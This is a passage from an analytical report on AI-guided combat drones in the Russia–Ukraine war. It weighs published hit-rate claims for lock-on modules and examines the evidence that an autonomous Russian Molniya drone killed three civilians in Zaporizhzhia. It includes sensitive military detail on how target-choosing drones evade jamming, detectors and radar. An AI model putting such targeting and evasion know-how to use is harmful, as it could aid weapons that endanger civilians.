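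The drones recovered on the Ukrainian side are also a poor sample, because a drone that locks on and hits its target destroys itself, while one that fails may come down whole. Investigators who study captured drones therefore see more failures and early versions than good ones. The same applies to the Russian reports on Hornet wreckage.

Each army also learns about the other's lock-on by watching its unencrypted drone video. The recording of the Ukrainian attack with the "Aim" and "Attacking" messages became public because Russians had intercepted the drone's video, according to Euromaidan Press.

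### How far lock-on has spread

The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024 made up about half a per cent of that year's output. NORDA's 15,000 sales came to less than 0.4 per cent of the four million drones a year that Ukraine then claimed it could produce. Kateryna Chernohorenko, a deputy defence minister, told Reuters that the forces were using such drones selectively, in special operations. Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw small-scale use by developers competing to become the standard supplier.

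As of June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War still saw no large-scale use of these drones. It attributed the delay to weak guidance software and both armies' shift to fibre-optic drones. It said shortages of money, computing power and specialists also held Ukraine back.

In September 2025, when Vyriy began mass production, Azhnyuk predicted that most front-line drones would have similar guidance within six to nine months, or by June 2026 at the latest. These are the main figures since 2024 for checking his prediction.

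| Date | Number | What it counts | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | over 15,000 sold, over 10,000 delivered | Copies of NORDA's software, sold to drone makers | NORDA, to Reuters |
| November 2025 | about 20 brigades | Users of TFL-1 | RBC-Ukraine |
| February 2026 | over 5,000 a year, planned | Medium-range drones from Auterion and Airlogix | Auterion, to Janes |
| July 2026 | tens of thousands a month | Drones with The Fourth Law's modules | The Defender, via DroneXL |
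| From July 2026 | 50,000 in all | Shrike FPV drones with Auterion's guidance | Auterion, to Rozouvan |

The figures can't be added together, because some count software copies and others count brigades, plans or finished drones. They do show growth, as the Shrike order alone is five times the entire Ukrainian order for 2024.

Whether Azhnyuk was right depends on what "tens of thousands" means. At 20,000 modules a month, his company would equip 240,000 drones a year, and at 90,000 it would equip more than a million. OSW expected Ukraine to build just over two million FPV drones in 2025. If Ukraine built the same number in 2026, between an eighth and a half would carry his company's module, and the share would be lower if output grew. Other suppliers add to the total, so a majority is possible but has not been shown. Drones fitted with a module may also go to crews that have never trained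 with it.

Medium-range drones followed in spring 2026, and guidance spread faster among them than among FPV drones. Axe puts Ukraine's output at tens of thousands of medium-range drones a year, against millions of FPV drones, so a few thousand guidance sets a month could equip most of the medium-range ones. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry says these aircraft increasingly use AI to navigate without reliable satellite signals and to identify targets in the last part of the flight.

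The drones described here still need a link until the operator has marked the target, because the operator needs a picture to do so. The Azov crews rely on satellite and other links to get that far. RSIS (2026), an international-affairs school in Singapore, judged in July 2026 that autonomous guidance makes drones immune to jamming by removing the need for a link to the operator, which goes too far for these systems. Its judgement that Russian jamming had not kept pace fits the success of the strikes on supply roads.

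### What crews report about daily use

Mex, a pilot in the 58th Brigade, credited guidance with his hit on a tank 20 kilometres away, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025). His brigade also appears in The Fourth Law's publicity. In Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025), its commander, Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, said that his pilots had flown with the company's TFL-1 since March 2025 and that it had proved especially valuable in special missions. Reuters doesn't name the system Mex used, but it may have been TFL-1, in which case both statements are one brigade's opinion of one product.

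Mex said his guidance system has a memory trained on motorcycles, cars and other vehicles. If he sets a point two or three kilometres away from a car during the approach, he said, the system adjusts to the car. He seems to mean that he marks the spot from roughly that distance and the software then settles on the vehicle. A pilot with a poor picture therefore doesn't have to mark the target to within a few pixels, but if two vehicles are close together, the software may choose the one he didn't mean.

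Heorhii Volkov's unit in the Khartiia Brigade uses guided drones mainly against supply vehicles 20 to 30 kilometres behind the front. CEPA describes one attack in which a reconnaissance drone detects movement near a tree line, and Volkov orders a strike when a vehicle appears on the screen. The attack drone starts about 20 kilometres away. Its link is patchy as it closes in, but its lock on the vehicle holds and it dives. Other drones then fly over to confirm the hit.

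Volkov's operators have to recheck automatic locks because the software produces false targets. When he spoke, fibre-optic drones still dominated the front while units waited for better software. Beyond 30 kilometres, his crews also need light payloads, little wind and nearly perfect batteries, so weather can limit their attacks as much as jamming does.

Units seem to buy the modules cautiously. One unit that doubted TFL-1 waited until its first ten launches had all hit before ordering more, and then ordered just 30. The 412th Nemesis Brigade, which fights between Zaporizhzhia and Pokrovsk, bought 100 modules. A pilot with the call sign Jazz said that about half of 20 launches had succeeded, according to Inshe TV's summary. Toni, an engineer in the same brigade, said that many makers were working on such guidance but that getting it to work was extremely hard. He added that recognising people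 reliably would take better cameras.

DroneXL wrote that terminal guidance was already standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet in October 2025. But that autumn, a Ukrainian serviceman with the call sign Bison told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that his side was not yet using such systems widely in practice. He said terminal guidance sometimes works adequately, but a gust of wind near the ground can push the drone off course, and the algorithm can't send it round for a second try.

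Both descriptions may be accurate, but for different units. Ukraine's Arms Monitor found that guidance had reached brigades very unevenly and many soldiers had no experience of it because nobody had issued it to them.

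## Reported hit rates and what they measure

Published hit rates for lock-on drones range from about 50 to 100 per cent. The best-known figure comes from CSIS, which reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. If that is right, a crew needs one or two drones for a target that used to take eight or nine. But hardly any published rates include the number of launches, and most come from people who build, buy or sell the drones.

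### The published figures

In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that FPV drones hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 per cent. The official expected AI guidance to raise the rate to about 80 per cent, a forecast made when few units had lock-on.

Eight months later CSIS reported much the same figure as already achieved. It relied on interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on the numbers. Some of them had presumably seen the drones used, so their agreement is some evidence. But CSIS gives no number of launches, and a figure of 80 per cent had been in the press for months, so the interviewees may have been repeating one another.

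The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) cites the range as evidence that AI's effect is already measurable, although CSIS had published it more than a year earlier and had made no measurements of its own.

Jajcay kept the best record of hit rates for drones without lock-on. On his team, 43 per cent of sorties succeeded, meaning the drone reached the right target, hit it and exploded. The rate drops to between 20 and 30 per cent if he includes missions that commanders requested but the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming.

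The Fourth Law publishes multiples instead of hit rates. Litnarovych, a news writer at UNITED24 Media, reported the company's claim that TFL-1 raises mission success two to five times for 10 to 20 per cent more money. By September 2025 the company's head was giving UNITED24 Media a figure of two to four times. Converting a multiple into a hit rate requires the starting rate, which varies a great deal between crews.

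There are two small counts of actual launches for the same module. In one, all ten launches hit, which won over a sceptical unit. In the other, the Nemesis Brigade succeeded with about half of its first 20. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* summarises the Le Monde report behind both counts and adds that some of the ten targets were in "radio shadow", where terrain blocks the signal.

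The table lists these figures with two others, the September 2026 test of moving-target guidance and a Russian unit's claim.

| Source | Sample | What the figure covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official quoted by Reuters, July 2024 | Not given | FPV drones, mostly without lock-on | 30–50%; new pilots as low as 10%; 80% forecast with AI |
| CSIS, March 2025 | Interviews, no launch count | "Target engagement success" | From 10–20% to 70–80% |
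| Jajcay, June 2025 | One team, six months, no lock-on | Sorties ending in a hit and an explosion | 43% |
| The Fourth Law, 2025 | Not given | "Mission success", later "effectiveness" | 2–5 times, later 2–4 times |
| Velhan, November 2025 | 10 test launches of TFL-1 | Hits on the chosen target | 10 of 10 |
| Velhan, November 2025 | First 20 combat uses by one brigade | "Successful" strikes | About half |
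| Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, September 2026 | Seven makers, up to three attempts each | Hits on one moving vehicle at a test site | Six makers hit at least twice |
| EurAsian Times, undated | Russian counter-drone unit's estimate | Ukrainian FPV drones that never arrive | 90% |

There seems to be no published Russian hit rate for Russia's own lock-on drones.

### Large numbers that are not hit rates

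Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* reports defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov's announcement of the 819,000 video-verified strikes in 2025 but does not give the number of launches. The Institute for the Study of War puts Ukraine's production of FPV drones that year at close to three million, so confirmed strikes equalled roughly 27 per cent of the drones built. If a quarter of those drones were too faulty to take off, as on Jajcay's team, confirmed strikes equalled about 36 per cent of the usable ones.

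That calculation is crude. It includes strikes by bombers, which can each hit many targets, and this raises the result. It also includes FPV drones built in 2025 that were still in storage at the end of the year, which lowers it. The result falls between the rates for ordinary crews and for good ones, so it is plausible, but it doesn't confirm either rate.

Fedorov also said that drones destroy more than 80 per cent of enemy targets. That figure is the drones' share of all the targets Ukraine destroys, and an army could reach it with a hit rate of 10 per cent by launching enough drones. The same applies to the figure for the Ukrainian long-range drone that reportedly carries out up to 80 per cent of successful refinery attacks. Both figures are unrelated to the 80 per cent forecast for AI guidance, though they are easily confused with it.

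The figures for 2026 mostly measure how much the armed forces use guidance. A defence source told Janes in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. The ministry also reported a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes since January, but this is a count, not a rate. Units could have achieved it by launching ten times as many guided drones with the same hit rate.

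### Checking CSIS's arithmetic

CSIS expresses the benefit as a change in the success rate, as a multiple, and as a number of drones per target. These three figures are not very consistent with each other.

CSIS says strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed. Its reported rise in success rates, from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, could be a gain of anywhere from 3.5 times (20 to 70 per cent) to eight times (10 to 80 per cent). The claim matches these ranges only if the starting rate is close to 20 per cent.

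One divided by the hit rate gives the average number of drones per hit: ten at 10 per cent, five at 20 per cent, and 1.25 to 1.4 at 70 to 80 per cent. CSIS's "eight or nine" drones implies a starting rate of 11 to 12.5 per cent, near the bottom of its range, but its multiple implies a starting rate near the top.

The figure of eight or nine could also come from counting how many ordinary drones it takes to match one guided drone. If each ordinary drone has a 15 per cent chance of hitting, independent of the others, eight have a 73 per cent chance of scoring at least one hit and nine have a 77 per cent chance. A single guided drone with a hit rate of 70 to 80 per cent has about the same chance. CSIS doesn't explain where its numbers came from, but soldiers who plan attacks might well think of it this way.

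"Per target" is also ambiguous, because a vehicle may need several hits. At a 75 per cent hit rate, two hits take 2.7 drones on average. One or two drones per target is therefore plausible for a van but optimistic for destroying a tank.

Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50 per cent. If guidance brings both groups to 70 to 80 per cent, the success rate is multiplied by about five to eight for ordinary crews but only 1.4 to 2.7 for skilled ones, so no single multiple describes both.

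### Reaching the area, finding a target, finishing the attack

A drone has to get to the target area, its pilot has to find a target there and get close enough to mark it, and the drone then has to complete the attack. The hit rate per launch is the product of the three:

hits per launch = share that reach the area × share of those that find a target × share of those that finish the attack

Lock-on mainly improves the last of these. In an invented example, crews launch 100 drones, 70 reach the area, and pilots find targets for 50. Of those 50, 15 hit when flown by hand and 45 hit with lock-on. The hit rate depends heavily on which drones are counted. The first row also includes drones that never took off, based on Jajcay's finding that a quarter were faulty.

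| Hits as a share of | By hand | With lock-on |
|---|---|---|
| 133 drones delivered to the crews | 11% | 34% |
| 100 drones launched | 15% | 45% |
| 70 drones that reached the area | 21% | 64% |
| 50 drones whose pilots found a target | 30% | 90% |

In every row, lock-on triples the hit rate. But comparing hand-flown drones per launch (15 per cent) with guided drones per target found (90 per cent) makes the gain look sixfold. Even perfect lock-on would give only 50 per cent per launch here, since half the drones never find a target.

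CSIS may have compared whole missions with final approaches alone. Its hit rate of 10 to 15 per cent for ordinary crews covers whole missions. Its 70 to 80 per cent is for drones using what it calls autonomous navigation, and the Ukrainian military's "last-mile" navigation begins only after the operator has confirmed a target. If 70 to 80 per cent is the share of confirmed targets that drones hit, and half of launched drones get as far as a confirmed target, the rate per launch would be 35 to 40 per cent. That would still be more than double the rate for hand-flown drones.

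A rate of 75 per cent per launch is possible, but hard to believe for an average stretch of front in early 2025. If lock-on worked nine times out of ten, about 83 of every 100 drones would have to arrive and find a target. That could happen where a reconnaissance drone is already watching the target and the only jammer is on the target vehicle.

Jajcay's tally shows how much a real crew might have gained from terminal guidance. Out of every 100 sorties, 43 succeeded, and in about ten more the drone hit its target but didn't explode. Radio trouble ended about 37. The remaining ten or so failed for other reasons, such as crashes into trees, flat batteries and misses.

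If lock-on had enabled all 37 drones lost to radio trouble to hit their targets, the total number of hits would have been 90. About a fifth of the warheads that reached a target didn't explode, so about 73 of the 90 would have exploded, 1.7 times as many as actually did. But some of the 37 must have gone down before the pilot had a target in view. If half did, the team's success rate would have risen from 43 to about 58 per cent.

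A crew that already succeeds 43 per cent of the time can't do more than 2.3 times better, because no rate can exceed 100 per cent. The Fourth Law's claim of "four times" is possible only for a crew that starts at 25 per cent or below, and its earlier claim of "five times" only at 20 per cent or below. Both claims could be true of new pilots or heavily jammed sectors, but not of Jajcay's team.

The modules can also help a drone reach the target area. Like TFL-1, VGI-9 has a cruise mode for crossing a jammed stretch, and CSIS says this feature alone significantly increases the chance of success. A unit that buys a module may therefore benefit from more than lock-on, particularly where there are Russian jammers along the front line.

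For long-range drones the limit is much lower. When only about ten out of 100 to 150 get through to a well-defended site, even perfect guidance in the last kilometre can't raise the hit rate above 7 to 10 per cent. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) puts the price of each drone at up to $80,000. At that price, getting one drone through costs $800,000 to $1.2 million, and better terminal guidance can only make that drone more likely to hit its target.

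### Ten out of ten, and half of twenty

Ten hits in ten launches does not prove that a drone almost always hits, because a drone with a true hit rate of 75 per cent would produce that result in about one in 18 sets of ten launches. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the hit rate is 69 to 100 per cent after ten hits in ten launches, and 27 to 73 per cent after ten hits in 20.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two samples. If the drones had the same underlying hit rate in both, all ten trial launches hitting and ten of the other 20 missing would happen less than 1% of the time. Conditions probably differed, and the trial crews may have had an easier target or help from the manufacturer. A trial that went badly would also probably not have been publicized.

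The combat result comes from a small sample but is probably the most realistic published hit rate for a lock-on FPV drone. It is three to five times the 10 to 15 per cent that CSIS gives for ordinary crews, which would support The Fourth Law's claim, but only slightly better than Jajcay's 43 per cent without lock-on. The right comparison depends on how often the Nemesis Brigade hit without the module, which isn't public.

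Even the reported success rate of one half is uncertain, because two retellings of Le Monde describe it differently. Velhan writes that half of the first 20 strikes succeeded, while Inshe TV's Ukrainian summary gives the figure as half of 20 launches. If the pilot was counting only drones that began an attack, the success rate per launch was lower than half.

The September 2026 test against a moving armoured vehicle was larger and had clear rules. Each drone flew two kilometres, and a maker needed two hits in three attempts to pass. Brave1 said this was the first test of the technology on such a scale under a single scenario (LB.ua, 2026).

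The ministry didn't publish the number of hits, but the rules imply a range. If all seven teams used their three attempts, the six that passed each hit two or three times, and the seventh hit at most once. That makes 12 to 19 hits in 21 attempts, or 57 to 90 per cent.

That range includes CSIS's 70 to 80 per cent, and it covers a moving target. But Ukraine's Ministry of Defence did not mention jamming in its announcement, the drones flew two kilometres instead of ten, and the teams came from the manufacturers. In effect, the test measured how well the drones could finish an attack and, to a lesser extent, how well they could find a target.

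### Why the numbers lean one way

Differences in pilot skill probably distort reported hit rates the most. According to CSIS, skilled operators succeed two to five times as often as ordinary ones even without terminal guidance. If units give the new modules to their best pilots first and compare the results with the average, they will see a large gain even if the modules do nothing.

Guidance might also help less skilled pilots most. CSIS reports that soldiers learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, whereas the basic course for Ukrainian drone pilots takes about five weeks, according to Jajcay, and its graduates still need practice. Pilots using guidance still have to fly the drone to where they can mark a target. It would be fairer to report the module's hit rates separately for novices and experts.

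Choosing easier targets also raises the hit rate. Units will get good results if they avoid using lock-on at the tree-covered front line and save it for radars or vehicles that are already burning. So will crews that attack targets another weapon has already hit. Most of Jajcay's sorties were against such targets, which raises his 43 per cent figure too. He estimates that fewer than 10 per cent of missions achieved something only an FPV drone could do.

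Scroll.media reported in 2025 that units earned an extra point for each target they destroyed with a guided drone. It values a point at roughly 10,000 hryvnias of equipment, more than half the price of Vyriy's guided ten-inch drone. The bonus encourages crews to try the technology, presumably by design, but it also gives them a reason to report a strike as guided when the pilot steered most of the way. If the bonus still applied in 2026, it may account for part of the tenfold rise in the ministry's figures.

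Relying on video confirmation can make a reported hit rate too high or too low. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones and sees 40 hit and 20 miss, but loses video from the other 40 before it can see the result. The unit can report a hit rate of 67 per cent by counting only the drones whose result it saw, or 40 per cent by counting every launch. The true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent. Lock-on makes this problem worse because its main use is on flights that lose video. Unless another drone is watching, the crew can't tell whether an attack succeeded after they lost contact.

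People also mean different things by a hit. Jajcay counts one only if the drone explodes, and without that requirement his rate would be about 53 per cent. CSIS found a looser standard among operators, which is that the drone lands within a "reasonable" distance of the aim point. By that standard, a drone that strikes a tank's thick front armour is a success, and perhaps so is one that lands beside a truck. The Fourth Law's "effectiveness" could mean hits, destroyed targets or damage per dollar.

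Finally, a multiple can rise because unguided drones are hitting less often. In mid-2025 Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, told Euromaidan Press that the percentage of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. If jamming cuts the unguided rate from 20 to 10 per cent while guided drones stay at 40 per cent, the maker can truthfully advertise four times the hit rate instead of twice, without having improved its product. The larger multiple is still the relevant one for a unit in a jammed sector.

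The low starting rates for manual drones also come from sources with reasons to report them. The Russian unit that reported stopping 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones was describing its own work, and the companies that CSIS interviewed sell autonomous guidance as a remedy for manual drones' failures. Jajcay argues that FPV drones are overrated, yet he found a success rate of 43 per cent. Ordinary crews may therefore do better than 10 to 15 per cent.

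### The operators who were not convinced

Soldiers who complained to Euromaidan Press in mid-2025 about problems with trees, puddles and moving vehicles described performance far below a 70 to 80 per cent hit rate. A pilot from the 110th Mechanized Brigade called the guidance "raw, unfinished tech".

The critics don't give hit rates either, and their experience may come from the badly configured kits that put units off in 2024. One of them, Heorhii Volkov, commands a unit that uses guided drones. He seems to object that the software works in some places and not in others, which an average hit rate would hide.

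The scale of use in 2026 supports Axe's view that the technology has since matured. An army doesn't normally use 10,000 Hornets in three months if they keep missing, although a weapon with a modest hit rate can still be worth using in large numbers.

DroneXL calculates that, on The Fourth Law's claims, a drone that costs 10 to 20 per cent more and hits two to four times as often would make each successful strike 40 to 70 per cent cheaper. The arithmetic is right, but the module would be worth buying for a much smaller gain. If it adds 10 per cent to the price, it pays for itself once hits rise by more than a tenth, for instance from 15 to 17 per 100 launches. Rapid adoption is therefore weak evidence for a fourfold improvement.

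### What a fair comparison would need

The simplest fair test would use the same crews and the same drones, with lock-on enabled or disabled at random before each launch. TFL-1 already has a manual mode, so a unit wouldn't need two kinds of drone. Randomising would stop crews from saving the guidance for easy targets, and using the same crews would take pilot skill out of the comparison.

The testers would have to log every drone they prepared, including those that failed on the ground, and record whether each one reached the area, found a target and finished its attack. A second drone would film the impact so that attacks could still be counted after the video link was lost. The testers would also have to define a hit beforehand and report results separately for open ground, woods, moving targets and different levels of jamming.

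A small test could check the bigger claims. By the usual statistical standards, about 35 launches in each group would be enough to detect a difference between hit rates of 15 and 45 per cent. Detecting a difference between 43 and 55 per cent, closer to what Jajcay's team might have gained, would take around 270 in each. Both tests would need fewer launches than the 2,000-plus successful strikes Ukraine recorded each day in 2025.

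Commanders may not want to switch off a useful system in combat to collect statistics, but manufacturers could run the comparison at a test site with jammers on. Ukraine has already tried parts of this in separate trials. The spring 2026 trials of new FPV drones included jamming, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that "certain" designs completed the full cycle, which suggests that others didn't. The September test had a single scenario and a pass mark, but did not include hand-flown drones for comparison.

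The ministry says it bases most of its purchasing on battlefield results, so it probably holds much better data than it has released. It has good reason to keep that data secret, because Russia could use it to see which jammers work and where. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of lock-on and hand-flown drones under the same conditions.

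## Drones that choose the target themselves

Lock-on works only if the operator marks a target before the link breaks. Developers in Russia and Ukraine are trying to remove this last need for a link. The crew sends the drone to a place, where it attacks an object of a type its software has been trained to recognise. Ukrainian investigators believe that a Russian drone of this kind killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026.

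### What moves from the operator to the software

Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law told LB.ua that a fully autonomous drone has to do six things without help: reach the area, detect objects, identify them, track a moving target, decide to attack, and carry out the attack. Lock-on automates only the tracking and the attack. Savanevskyi expects developers to add the other abilities to different drones one at a time and combine them once they all work.

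Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash or Flesh, has described how the Russian version searches for targets. Novyny.LIVE's *Російські дрони зі ШІ самі знаходять цілі* (2026) quotes him as saying that a crew can set a drone to find a railway line, follow it until a train appears and hit the locomotive. Another drone may look for a warehouse, which it recognises by its shape and the trucks parked beside it. Glavcom reports his third example, a drone that flies along a road looking for trucks and fuel tankers. Beskrestnov advised Ukraine's defence minister and later its president, so he has access to wreckage and military reports, but his descriptions come from the side under attack.

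The human decision comes earlier and is more general than with lock-on. With lock-on, the operator has seen the truck they mark, and the drone usually reaches it within about a minute. The Molniya flies 30 to 60 kilometres, according to Channel 24. At 100 km/h, it would reach a target at that distance 18 to 36 minutes after its crew could last intervene, and the crew may never have seen the object it hits.

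The larger the search area, the more objects the software can choose from. A drone sent to one petrol station can choose only among the things there, while a drone sent along 20 kilometres of road can choose among everything on it. Passing more objects also makes mistakes more likely. If a recogniser mistakes one harmless object in 100 for a target, it will make that mistake on about 18 per cent of flights past 20 harmless objects and about 87 per cent of flights past 200, unless it finds a real target first.

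When several objects pass the threshold, the software also needs a rule for picking one, such as choosing the nearest, the largest or the one with the best score. Neither army has published its rule.

### Why jamming has nothing left to cut

In the earlier worked example, a jammer's noise reached the drone 4,000 times stronger than the operator's commands. Drowning out those commands does not affect a drone that does not need them. Savanevskyi told LB.ua that jamming becomes pointless once a computer makes all the decisions, and that defenders will need new interceptors instead.

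Beskrestnov says the Russian drones navigate by camera instead of satellite, so satellite jamming should not send them off course. At night they can follow lit highways, and Novyny.LIVE reports that he thinks Ukraine may have to black out its roads and streets again.

Defenders also lose their warning, because portable drone detectors pick up the radio signals that a drone sends, and a drone with no links sends none. Zakharchenko (2026) reported on 3 July in *Kremlin Employing AI-Controlled Attack, Recce Drones Over Zaporizhzhia* that the new Molniyas might evade these detectors. Beskrestnov told the public the same day that a detector would no longer save them.

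A drone without a link can also fly lower. A radio-controlled drone has to stay high enough to keep its operator's signal, whereas Beskrestnov estimates that the autonomous ones can fly at 20 to 40 metres. A radar on a ten-metre mast, with a row of 15-metre trees 300 metres in front of it, would have a line of sight to a drone flying at 200 metres from more than 11 kilometres away, but to one flying at 30 metres only from 1.2 kilometres. At 90 km/h, the high drone would give more than seven minutes' warning and the low one 48 seconds.

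Defenders can only shoot the drone down, block its way or confuse its camera. In the Zaporizhzhia area, they have hung about 240 miles (390 kilometres) of netting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. They have also propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to make the tanks harder for the software to recognise.

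The attacker gives something up as well, because the crew can't redirect the drone if a better target appears.

### The V2U

Russia seems to have first tried autonomous target selection on the V2U, a small attack drone that Tom's Hardware says has been in combat use since February 2025. It is probably the Russian drone reported in May 2025 to be selecting its own targets at the front. Ukraine's military intelligence service lists it as a loitering munition with artificial intelligence, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. A loitering munition is a drone that can wait or search over an area before it attacks.

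The intelligence service thinks the Russians gave the V2U camera-based navigation because Ukrainian jamming had badly disrupted satellite navigation, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

Beskrestnov repeatedly wrote that the Russians were using the V2U to train a neural network. It is unclear how they would do that, because a drone without a link returns no data. They could record pictures on other flights and improve the software on the ground, or learn from footage that others shot. Beskrestnov has noticed Russian channels offering money for videos of Shahed strikes, and he thinks the buyers want to analyse how well their visual navigation works.

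On 1 July 2026 he reported that a Molniya with no control antenna had attacked a Ukrainian site. It carried only a camera and a computer, an arrangement he had previously seen only on the V2U, according to UNIAN. He called it a bad sign. The V2U was a specialised drone, but the Molniya is made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam, so Russia can build it cheaply and in large numbers. It carries up to five kilograms of explosive.

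### The strike of 6 July 2026

The main account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is an investigation that The New York Times published on 24 August. Its reporters relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises the evidence point by point, and Rzeczpospolita, The Insider and Tom's Hardware add details. All four draw on the Times investigation, so their agreement with it isn't independent confirmation.

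Zaporizhzhia lies less than 20 kilometres from the front. On 6 July about six Russian drones approached the city. One dropped steeply towards a petrol station, struck the wall of an apartment building beside it and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Bubynets had tried to run as the drone came towards her, and she died after reaching hospital.

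The investigators think the crew programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Near the station, its software was supposed to choose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. They believe the drone failed to fly around the building on the way. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, told the Times that machines were now making the decision to strike. He thinks the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes and will correct them.

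Savanevskyi gave LB.ua a different explanation in October. Asked about Russian strikes on civilians in general, he said that the Russians don't care whom they hit and train the software to attack any moving object. Propane tanks don't move, so his explanation doesn't fit the investigators' account of this strike. He works for a guidance company and was not part of the investigation.

### What each piece of evidence shows

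The investigators had to rule out two simpler explanations. A pilot might have steered the drone by radio, or the drone might have followed a programmed route to a fixed point without recognising anything.

| Finding | Pilot steering by radio | Programmed route to a fixed point | Software choosing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control antennas | Almost rules it out | Fits | Fits |
| No radio signals from the group | Very unlikely | Fits | Fits |
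| Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | Fits, because lock-on needs a computer too | Fits, for navigation by camera | Fits |
| Stored terrain images | Possible | Fits | Fits |
| Code with types of object to attack | Possible, as an aid to lock-on | Hard to explain | Fits |
| Crash into a wall beside the station | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The missing antennas first made air-defence commanders suspect that no human was steering. If a drone is recovered whole, a missing antenna is strong evidence that no pilot was controlling it by radio. An explosion can destroy an antenna, so its absence is weaker evidence about the drone that killed the three civilians. Rzeczpospolita notes that even a drone without an antenna did not necessarily choose its target, because it could have flown a programmed route.

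Air-defence officials said that none of the drones in the group was transmitting. A drone can receive commands without transmitting, but a pilot would have had no video from it, and with no antennas it could not have received his commands either. A fibre-optic drone would also be silent and have no antennas, but investigators would expect to find a spool of cable, and Beskrestnov's description of the Molniya from 1 July mentions only the camera and computer.

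The Jetson Orin is a small computer for robots and image processing, and versions start at $249. Nvidia confirmed that the devices in the Times's photographs were its own. It said it sells them to students, developers and startups, that they are not available in Russia, and that it can't track them after a sale. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the module the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. But the same computer can also run lock-on or compare the ground with a map. Ukraine has also reported Jetson Orins in an upgraded Shahed and in the S-71M cruise missile, so finding one in a drone shows that the drone could process images, but little about what it used them for.

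The code is much better evidence. The computer was not encrypted, so the Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images and the instructions. They said the code showed which types of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, concluded that its makers had trained it in a virtual environment to track particular objects. A drone that only flies to a fixed point doesn't need such code. Without a link, nobody could have approved the object it found.

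It is less clear which drone the code came from. Meduza refers to the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while Tom's Hardware refers to modules from this attack and from intact test drones. Officials showed Times reporters the wreckage of two unexploded drones, which Rzeczpospolita says came from earlier attacks. Meduza says the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. If its computer was too badly damaged to read, the investigators may have inferred its behaviour from other drones of the same type.

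The crash doesn't settle the question either. A drone flying straight at propane tanks its camera could see would not have hit a wall. This drone may have seen the tanks and then dropped below the straight path or swung wide in a turn, or it may not have found a target yet. A drone diving at a stored map position would have hit the same wall if its map didn't include the building's height.

According to Rzeczpospolita, Bondar said that if the findings were confirmed, this would be the first documented case of civilians dying in an attack by a Russian drone with such a system. The Insider and Tom's Hardware omit the condition, which matters because nobody outside Ukraine appears to have examined the code. Her statement also covers only civilians killed by Russian drones. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, though it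 names neither the drones nor the unit.

Ukraine has reasons to publicise the finding, which puts pressure on Western suppliers whose parts reach Russia and presents Russia as the side that removed human control. But Beskrestnov had described an antenna-less Molniya with a computer five days earlier, so the investigators did not invent this type of drone to explain three deaths. The published evidence makes it likely that the Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia could recognise and attack certain objects without a pilot. It is somewhat less certain that the drone on 6 July had picked out a target before it crashed.

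Even if the investigators are right, a person still chose the petrol station. The software arguably chose only where on the station to strike, much as the Spiderweb drones may have looked for the weak spot on a bomber. But unlike with lock-on, the crew had not marked a particular object. The drone could have attacked a tank delivered to the station that morning, or anything nearby that looked like one, and no one would have been able to check.

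### Russian accounts

Russia does not seem to have responded publicly to the Times's finding. In May 2026, before the strike, the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov was asked about strikes on Kyiv and gave Russia's general position that its forces hit only military or near-military objects, according to Rambler's *В Кремле назвали цели ударов российских военных на Украине*.

Russian news sites have written about the drones themselves, mainly by quoting Ukrainians. In *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026), Life.ru, which receives money from Russia's digital ministry, presented Beskrestnov's discovery of 1 July as a success for the defence industry against Ukrainian jamming. On 4 September, after the Times had published its investigation, Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026) repeated Beskrestnov's statement that Russian forces load "smart" Molniyas with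 the features of particular buildings and vehicles. The article neither confirms nor denies this and does not mention the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

These reports are not independent evidence, because their information came from Ukraine. At most, they show that Russian outlets don't mind readers believing the drones exist.

### How many autonomous Molniyas there are

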